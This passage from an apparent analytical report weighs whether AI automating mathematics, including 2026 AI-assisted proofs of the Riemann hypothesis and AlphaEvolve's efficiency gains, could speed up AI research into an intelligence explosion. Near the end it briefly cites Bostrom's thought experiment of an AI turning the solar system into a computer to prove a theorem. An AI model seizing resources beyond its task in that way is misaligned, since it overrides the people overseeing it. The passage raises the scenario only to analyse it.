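Both returns exceed one in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

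Human work is the less likely obstacle, since the efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80 per cent of draws. Even with e at zero, where bottlenecks are strongest, his other baseline figures would give a capability return of about 1.35. On these numbers, how quickly the human share shrinks can matter more than the exact value of e.

But Tadepalli's baseline figures imply that better software alone removes about 69 per cent of the remaining human work every year. If people did half of AI research today, they would do about 16 per cent of it a year later. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take a person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If the last human tasks are hard for reasons other than length, the ceiling would rise more slowly than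 Tadepalli estimates.

The rate of efficiency growth is also very uncertain. Estimates in his sources range from about 9 per cent a year, for improvements that help equally at every scale of training, to more than threefold a year, for the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

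Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers, not what is needed to train new systems or run experiments. He describes it as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over the last human tasks. The omission of computing power for experiments matters most for his result, because if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the acceleration even when both returns are above one.

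## The view that automated mathematics would speed up AI

Jones expects bottlenecks to hold back pure mathematics less than most fields, because nearly all of the work is thinking. AI may therefore automate mathematics fairly early, but this could start an intelligence explosion only if the mathematics then improved AI. Proponents suggest three ways this could happen. New results could make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. Formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step, could remove errors from software and chips. AI could also learn general reasoning by training on mathematics, because a computer can check the answers.

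### Learning to reason by learning mathematics

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, made the fullest argument for mathematics as a training ground for AI. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) proposed an AI system that would learn to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs, a task he calls autoformalization. In an earlier draft, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and argued that the best chance of achieving this was to create a superhuman mathematician first.

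He reasons that anything people can specify precisely is mathematics, including the behaviour of a computer program or the consequences of a physical theory. A system that could learn to reason in any area of mathematics could therefore probably learn any science, once someone had formalised it.

The system has to read ordinary mathematical writing because people have formalised so little mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. An AI could invent its own statements to practise on, but nobody knows how to define which statements are interesting, and the AI might develop mathematics that people couldn't decipher.

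In Szegedy's proposal, the system writes several candidate translations of a passage, tries to prove or refute each one, and learns from those that turn out to be correct and nontrivial. Better reasoning lets it fill larger gaps in human arguments, and better translation gives it more material to reason about. Szegedy says this loop could fail if the first translator is too weak to start it, if the system trains on its own mistranslations and gets worse, or if it masters one area of mathematics but never progresses to the next.

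The translation part of the plan has advanced a long way. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that language models could translate 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly. In slides from the Topos Institute (2026), the head of an American defence research programme on mathematical AI described "amazing progress" in 2025 and named the companies Math Inc, Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. Autoformalization completed a large project on the prime number theorem that year, although people still checked and corrected translations and spelled out proofs by hand.

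But these successes came from language models first trained on general text. So far, general language ability has helped formal mathematics at least as much as the reverse.

Training AI on proofs resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which taught it only Go. Szegedy's argument depends on proofs teaching reasoning in general. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests instead that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Only experiments can settle whether skill at mathematics transfers to other tasks. If Szegedy is right, the theorems themselves need not be useful to AI, and much of the benefit may arrive before AI has automated mathematics, while it still has a lot to learn from its mistakes.

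### Why faster matrix multiplication would matter

The best-known attempt to improve AI through new mathematics concerns matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a grid of inputs by a grid of learned weights, and these multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI system.

The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method still works when each entry is itself a matrix, so applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. When it is applied repeatedly to large matrices, the number of operations grows as roughly the 2.81th power of their width instead of the cube.

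In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system specialised in matrix multiplication, cut the number of multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices to 47, but only in binary arithmetic, where every number is zero or one. Its successor AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications for complex numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe this in *AlphaEvolve* as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

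Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2 per cent, and five rounds of the method, enough for matrices about a thousand numbers wide, would save about 10 per cent. However, a complex number has two parts, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so this version doesn't help with the ordinary numbers in a neural network.

Later work removed that restriction. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works with ordinary numbers. It needs 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, mostly additions and subtractions, for a total of 252, compared with 112 for the school method. It saves work only when the entries are large blocks, which take far more work to multiply than to add. Even then, AI chips have circuits designed for the standard method, and the extra additions require moving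 more data.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve can work on any problem where a computer can score the answers. A person writes the scoring program and supplies a first solution, which can be very crude. Language models then propose changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and stores the results in a database. The next prompt includes some of the best programs so far, so improvements build on each other. In the 2025 version, a fast model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) supplied many ideas and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) supplied fewer but better ones.

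AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by modifying a standard program that searches for such methods. Over 15 rounds of changes, it altered how the program chose its starting values, added random noise and made the program penalise untidy answers. AlphaEvolve reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 sizes of matrix, though not for 3×3 matrices, where the record is still 23. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

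AlphaEvolve reportedly works better with better language models, so better AI does produce more mathematics of this kind, which is one half of a feedback loop. But people still do part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up.

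### What the savings amount to

The other half of the loop is the effect on AI. Google DeepMind reports these gains from AlphaEvolve in its own systems:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | A better way to divide up the calculation |
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% of worldwide computing power recovered | A simple rule for assigning jobs to machines |
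| FlashAttention, a routine in transformer models | up to 32.5% faster | Different low-level chip instructions |
| A circuit in Google's TPU chips for AI | no figure | Removal of unnecessary bits |

The white paper by Novikov and colleagues describes the same four projects, and none of them is the 48-multiplication method. The 1 per cent gain came from dividing a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip, which is skilled engineering but not a new theorem. People who cite the figure as a case of new mathematics speeding up AI are confusing two separate achievements.

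The gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent also shows a bottleneck. If making the routine 23 per cent faster cut total training time by 1 per cent, the routine must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time. Making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5 per cent.

AI training already becomes more efficient every year, so the saving is best measured against that trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023, and gives its own estimate of about 2.1. At these rates, a 1 per cent saving equals three and a half to five days of ordinary progress, and matching the trend would take 74 to 104 such savings every year. Even at 9 per cent a year, the slowest rate in Tadepalli's sources, the saving would equal only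 about six weeks of progress.

A one-off saving also doesn't change the growth rate. To change it, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding savings, and find them faster as the models behind it improved. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs and that it took two days to find better rules for managing computer memory, a task that had previously taken months of human effort. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is much larger than 1 per cent, but Klarna's model was probably much less optimised than Gemini to begin with. The follow-up gives no new figure for Gemini, which would be needed to tell whether the savings are accumulating.

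Later systems have made the method available to more people. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems.

There has also been theoretical progress. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best proven value of the exponent, the power at which the work grows for very large matrices, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers' new optimisation method accounted for about 60 per cent of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's refinements for the rest. If the exponent alone determined the amount of work, the new value would reduce it by about 0.2 per cent for matrices a million numbers wide. In practice it saves nothing, because methods of this kind have so much fixed overhead that nobody runs them. The last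 three improvements, made in successive years, have become progressively smaller.

### What proof-checked software and chips could save

Szegedy expected an autoformalization system to produce a precise specification, a working program and a proof that the program meets the specification, all at once. Engineers already do something similar for parts of chips. For example, AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU had to pass tests showing that the new circuit behaved exactly like the old one.

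Automated proofs could cut the time AI companies spend on testing, debugging, and review of AI-written code. They could also catch more errors in chip designs before factories make the chips. If such work took up a fifth of a project's time and proofs removed all of it, the project would go 1.25 times as fast.

The larger uncertainties would remain. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but someone still has to check that the specification describes what they intended. The Topos Institute slides list a version of this problem among the main challenges for autoformalization. No one can write a useful specification for "this change will make the model smarter", either. A training program can be free of errors and still produce a disappointing model, and researchers have to train the model to find out.

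### Proofs, lower bounds and methods

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI then suggested that solving such a problem seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. The two are less similar than they seem, because different kinds of mathematical result have very different effects on technology.

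A proof of something everyone already believed changes little by itself. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for decades and written hundreds of papers on what would follow from it. A program that relied on it ran no faster after the proof. The proof might contain new ideas that are useful elsewhere, but people have to find them first. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid argues that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works. His argument is weaker if AI systems apply the mathematics, since they may not need an explanation that a person can follow.

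A lower bound on difficulty shows that no method of a certain kind can do better than some limit. For example, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove that even approximate answers to some route-planning and grouping problems are hard to compute. A result like this could keep AI researchers from wasting years on an impossible goal, but it doesn't give them an alternative.

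Constructive results, which supply an actual method or object, are the kind that could improve AI directly. Manderscheid's example is compressed sensing. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. This made MRI scans much quicker, because taking the measurements was the slow part. He doubts that today's AI could have come up with compressed sensing alone, since it depended on asking the right question.

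Most constructions have no such use. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, which beat the previous record but does nothing for AI. An AI that automated mathematics could therefore produce an enormous number of theorems but very little mathematics that would speed up AI.

### Where past gains in AI came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the efficiency gains in language models to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They then extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model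 in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Neither of the two large gains came from a new theorem. Researchers adopted the transformer because it performed better in tests. Larger experiments corrected the earlier rule for balancing model size against data, which was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models.

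The exact shares are uncertain. The models in the study were very small by current standards, with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in measuring how the LSTM scales would change the figure of 352 a lot. The reconstructed total of about 3,360-fold is also well short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate that the study was meant to explain, and it excludes recent advances in reinforcement learning. But the error would have to be very large for most of the progress to have come from proofs.

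*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI could advance without much theory because researchers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it. Performance then improves even when nobody understands why. In medicine, ethical and practical limits rule out such rapid trial and error.

AI systems can now do the trial and error themselves. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent called Autoresearch try to speed up the training of a small chatbot that he had already spent months improving. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, it cut the training time by 18 per cent in a week. It chose better starting values and widened the span of text the model could attend to, and Karpathy said none of the changes were particularly novel. The agent found these gains by experiment, without any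 new mathematics, though they may not carry over to a large model.

A further problem is that the benefits of new algorithms, wherever they come from, can depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises AI's capability only if there is enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, even if automated mathematicians suddenly produced much better algorithms, these would achieve little until companies had built up more computing power.

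### Whether theory was scarce because mathematicians were

Someone who expects mathematics to speed up AI can reply that this history comes from a time when mathematics was slow. A useful theorem might take an expert years, while an engineer could test an idea in an afternoon, so AI companies chose experiments. If AI could produce theorems with almost no time or labor, theory might contribute far more than it has so far. In the terms of the single-field rule, w, the relevance of mathematics to AI, may be higher than past experience suggests.

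Matrix multiplication is a hard case for this reply. It is as central to computing as any problem mathematicians study, and they have worked on it for more than half a century. They have lowered the exponent from 2.81 to 2.37, but the methods behind the lowest exponents have no practical use, and more mathematicians might not have changed that.

The reply is more convincing about a theory of deep learning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers can miss it unless they spend heavily on computing power. A theory that predicted how well a model would scale from its design alone could replace many of the large tests. That would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, which may be the tightest limit on automated AI research. No one knows whether such a theory exists. The behaviour of large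 models may depend so much on the details of their training data that no short calculation can predict it.

This view would gain strong support if researchers used theory to predict that an untested design would outperform the transformer above a certain size, published the prediction, and then confirmed it by training the design. A more direct test would give two groups of AI agents the same chips and the same goal, such as training a language model more cheaply, but let only one group spend part of its computing power on theorems. If that group consistently did better as the models grew, the result would suggest that a shortage of mathematicians is a real constraint on AI. If the group that only ran experiments did just as well, the simpler explanation for the scarcity of theory would be that AI developers have little need for it.

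## What has followed from AI's advance in mathematics

In July 2025, the best AI systems could win gold in a mathematics competition for school students. Sixteen months later, one of them helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject. If automating mathematics can speed up AI, the effect should start to appear in this period.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

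At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Olympiad officials marked DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver level with two specialised systems that needed days for some problems. The 2025 systems were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

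The models were soon solving harder problems. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, or 42 problems out of 43, and had then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best score at launch would have been only about 9 per cent on the rest.

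A model may do well on a test because it has seen something similar in training. The First Proof project tries to rule this out by using research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, describes the project's second batch of ten problems, which the organisers gave to four AI systems built on models publicly available in late May 2026. For seven of the problems, expert referees judged at least one solution to be flawless or in need of only minor revision. Computing costs were tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao considers such controlled evidence rare, because companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made.

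AI began to settle well-known open problems at about the same time. Understanding AI dates the first case to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, OpenAI's answer is that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The case without such a force remains open. The solution is 166 pages long and cost OpenAI at least $15 million or so in computing. Aaronson wrote in mid-September that an OpenAI model had apparently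 verified it in Lean, but that probably no human had yet read and understood it.

People also did more of this work than the announcement might suggest. All sides agree that the work built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and a dispute over credit followed. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

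OpenAI then released hundreds of results at once in October. CNA counts 722 papers, and Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. OpenAI has since retracted some papers because of mistakes, and Manderscheid writes in CNA that most of the papers are beyond a human mathematician's understanding. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes checking every Lean proof in the release for internal consistency without understanding any of them. This kind of check can't verify papers that came without a formal proof.

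### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of the prime numbers to the points where the function now called the Riemann zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the conjecture as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

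According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked that the code states the right hypothesis and proves it. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept an incorrect proof. Within a day, the organisations declared full confidence in the result.

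Alpöge says he supplied the starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and looked for a similar situation in the real problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he was adapting a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, which uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The timeline in his note, which Claude compiled, starts on 6 October, and he had the proof by 15 November.

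This is the best available description of how the work was divided, but it comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude. Alpöge also admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics in Claude's part of the argument. Still, it is hard to read his account as a case of AI doing mathematics alone, because an expert who had prepared for this problem since he was a student chose the goal and the approach, then guided the search for about six weeks.

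The 17 million lines turned out to be mostly padding. On 25 November a group at Anthropic led by Luke Sernau published a version with about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this version, which is 99.6 per cent shorter, also passed independent computer checks. (Many newspapers repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later said that this was a joke.)

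The checking of a rival proof shows how useful AI has become as a referee. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. According to McBurnett, within ten days of learning about it, about ninety people and their coding agents had translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and shown that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

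### How much of mathematics AI now does

Tao argues that solving a problem involves a chain of five stages, of which mathematicians have traditionally rewarded only the first. He calls the last one canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural form, connect it to related results and teach it to students. He considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable. The Riemann proof had progressed unevenly through the five stages by the end of November 2026:

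| Stage | Progress with the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Complete, by Claude and Alpöge together |
| Verifying it | Complete by computer |
| Explaining it | Several long accounts, mostly drafted by AI, with no full independent human review |
| Acceptance by mathematicians | At an early stage; the Millennium Prize requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny |
| Canonicalisation | Still to come |

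Tao expects AI to find proofs faster than people can check, explain and absorb them, which would turn a shortage of proofs into a glut. The ceiling formula from the bottleneck argument gives a rough sense of the effect. Suppose each stage accounts for a fifth of the work in mathematics, and AI does unlimited amounts of the first two stages while people do the rest. Mathematicians could then produce at most 1.7 times as much fully absorbed mathematics as before if the stages can't substitute for each other at all, or 2.8 times as much if e is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real shares, but the example shows how AI could solve the most famous problem in mathematics without speeding up the field very much.

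This ceiling matters for AI only if AI developers need the later stages. Like Manderscheid, Tao thinks that many applications have to wait until mathematicians have absorbed the theory behind them, though a faster algorithm might not have to. He also points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people spent centuries tidying up. If future systems need more material of this quality, verified but unreadable proofs may not help them much.

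AI is also moving into the later stages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page explanation of the proof, though *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that several intermediate results still need readable proofs. Tao calls AI's record at explanation mixed, because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones, but he expects it to improve. An explanation can also be too polished, because readers learn which parts are hard from seeing a human author struggle with them.

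Tao's list starts with an open problem, so it leaves out where problems come from. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) criticises this omission, arguing that the stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics only after someone has made a claim.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, goes further in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He says that proving theorems is often not the hard part. His example is one of his own best theorems, whose proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that some result of this kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Others later used his definitions in a 700-page book, and he used one of them to solve a well-known problem. If he is right, counting solved problems overstates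 how much of mathematics AI has automated, because it gives AI full credit for solutions that use concepts people invented.

There is some numerical evidence for this criticism. When mathematicians need the same argument several times, they usually shorten the proof by proving that argument once as a separate result, called a lemma, and referring back to it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that spell everything out without lemmas. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73 per cent for the mostly human-written proofs in Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from how the proofs use automated tools. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

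AI tends to write proofs that work without finding the intermediate results that would make them short. It may be able to find such results even though it usually doesn't, since Claude helped make the Riemann proof about 230 times shorter within days. Inventing a concept that opens up a new area is harder than shortening a known argument. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, suggested in his 2026 medal lecture that AI would be able to invent such concepts within a few years, proposing both conjectures and insightful definitions.

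For the single-field rule, then, the automated share (f) is high for finding and checking proofs but much lower for mathematics as a whole. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports rough agreement at a May 2026 symposium that people were still needed to define the right concepts, understand why proofs work and decide which questions matter. Results since then have slightly weakened the case that people are needed to understand why proofs work, because AI now drafts many of the explanations. They provide less evidence about the other two tasks, since even in the Riemann case people had chosen the question 167 years earlier.

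### Whether AI in general sped up as well

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for each AI model. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. So AI as a whole improved at close to its usual pace during the thirteen months when AI went from Olympiad problems to a Millennium problem.

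The small excess over the trend is weak evidence because it depends on just two models and when OpenAI happened to release them. If Astra had come out two months later with the same score, the rate would have been just under 14 points a year.

The index can't cleanly test whether automated mathematics speeds up AI. It includes mathematical tests, such as FrontierMath, so it can rise because AI gets better at mathematics even if AI improves no faster at anything else. Mathematical advances may also take a long time to affect AI. AI settled its first well-known open problem only in May 2026, and a useful theorem found that month would have had to become a working method and then go into a training run that might take three months. The September score is also too early to reflect anything that came out of the October release or the Riemann proof.

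Even a clear acceleration in AI progress would not show that advances in mathematics had caused it. The systems that made these advances were general models, which companies had improved with more computing power, better training and a great deal of AI-written code. General progress in AI may therefore have led to the automation of mathematics, while that automation did little to speed up AI. The change at the Olympiad from specialised systems in 2024 to general ones in 2025 supports this reading.

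The index does provide evidence against a large and immediate effect. If better mathematical ability had quickly made AI better at everything else, the overall score should have risen visibly when the FrontierMath score rose from 5 to almost 98 per cent.

The content of the famous results also gives little reason to expect such a jump. The conjectures about unit distances, fluids and prime numbers have no obvious connection to training or running an AI system. Theoretical computer science is closer to AI, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes a run of major results by AI there too. It alludes to one about ω, the usual symbol for the exponent of matrix multiplication, but the methods behind earlier records for the exponent had no practical use.

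### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Mathematics could also improve AI through training, as Szegedy hoped, if learning to prove things makes a model better at reasoning in general. Researchers can test this much more directly than they can test the effect of new theorems.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models trained for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved as much in the other areas.

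These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and gets a reward when the answer is right. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general ability. Measurements showed that imitation had changed the models' internal workings much more, which fits this result.

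The experiment gives Szegedy's idea partial support. Training on mathematics can help elsewhere, but whether it does depends on the method, and leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning. However, the experiment used a small model, Qwen3-14B, and problems with known answers, so it doesn't show that a model able to prove a famous conjecture has gained the judgement to run a research project.

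The gains may also reach only nearby areas. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on six kinds of reasoning. The models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, even when they were trained on a different area. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that text, only when trained on those areas directly. This suggests that training on mathematics mostly draws out abilities a model already has. AI research involves a lot of coding and science, so it could benefit from this transfer, though perhaps less in the parts that little has been written about.

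METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI's progress across fields by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These mid-2025 figures are far below what current models can do, so only the pattern across fields is still of interest.

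The pattern fits both sides of the argument. Very different kinds of computer work improved at similar rates, as one would expect if the improvements had a general cause. Yet AI could be far ahead in one field and far behind in another. If the time horizon in one field is 64 times shorter than in another and doubles every four months, that field is two years behind. If an explosion depends on every part of AI research, such a gap could determine when it happens.

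### What mathematical milestones were said to foretell

In November 2021 Yudkowsky put the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at the Olympiad by 2025 above 16 per cent, and Christiano put it below 8. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps, won. No money was at stake. Christiano had said in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning, because he had given the event twice the probability.

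Christiano also said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a very fast take-off from about 30 per cent to about 50. This is roughly the change that one bit of evidence warrants, since doubling the odds takes 30 per cent to 46. The wager was therefore a useful but weak test of how predictable progress is. It did not test whether skill at mathematics would itself improve AI.

Forecasters did no better with harder problems. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026. These misses show that people are bad at judging which tasks will be hard for AI. They are a reason to distrust both confident claims that AI research won't be automated for decades and claims, based on the Riemann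 proof, that it must be next.

In a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. He says the hypothesis was the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that could produce one.

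This argument is stronger than one based on the symbolism of a famous problem. A company can measure whether a change to an AI system makes training cheaper or raises a test score, and AI systems can learn from those measurements. But a proof checker gives a definite answer about every step, while measuring a change to a large model may take weeks and many chips, and the test score may still be a poor guide to whether the model has become a better researcher.

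In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that has to prove it turns the solar system into a computer. In reality, a person and an existing model proved it in about six weeks. A proof of the hypothesis can therefore be a misleading warning sign, because AI became very good at proofs well before it had any ability to take over a solar system.

Others think that AI research must now be within reach because it is easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argues in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" now hold AI back in most fields, rather than a lack of intelligence. But these are much the same obstacles that the bottleneck argument relies on, and greater intelligence would not necessarily remove them.

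Understanding AI suggests, by contrast, that such skill may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. One reason, according to Defector's essay, is that pure mathematics and theoretical computer science are entirely deductive, while physics ultimately needs experiments to decide between logically possible theories. The essay mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

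AI research lies between these extremes, because it is mostly digital but still depends on experiments. The record in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the coding and proof in AI research than about choosing and interpreting large experiments.

In 2021, Christiano thought AI was unlikely to win even Olympiad gold by 2025. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises lectures in which he now predicts that AI will start to automate AI research as it has mathematics, bringing much faster gains in capability within a year or two. If AI is still improving by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index at the end of 2028, and people still choose and interpret most of the experiments, the contrary view will look much stronger.

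## What earlier automation of specialised work led to

The record of automation in mathematics covers little more than a year, but machines have been taking over other specialised work since the 1940s, long enough to see what followed. Each case can be assessed by how much of the work the machines did, whether the results improved the machines, and whether progress then sped up.

| Work automated | What machines took over | Feedback to computers or AI | Pace afterwards |
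|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation, from 1945 | Nearly all the arithmetic | Strong but indirect, through engineering | Steady growth |
| Writing machine code, from the 1950s | Translation into instructions | Direct | A large one-off gain, then slow improvement |
| Chip design, from the 1970s | Most of the detailed drawing and checking | Direct | A steady exponential, with ever more researchers |
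| Neural-network design, from 2016 | Choosing among designs people had outlined | Direct but small | A design by people soon mattered more |
| Protein structures, from 2020 | Prediction of most structures | Almost none | A leap in biology, no visible effect on AI |

### Large gains with little feedback

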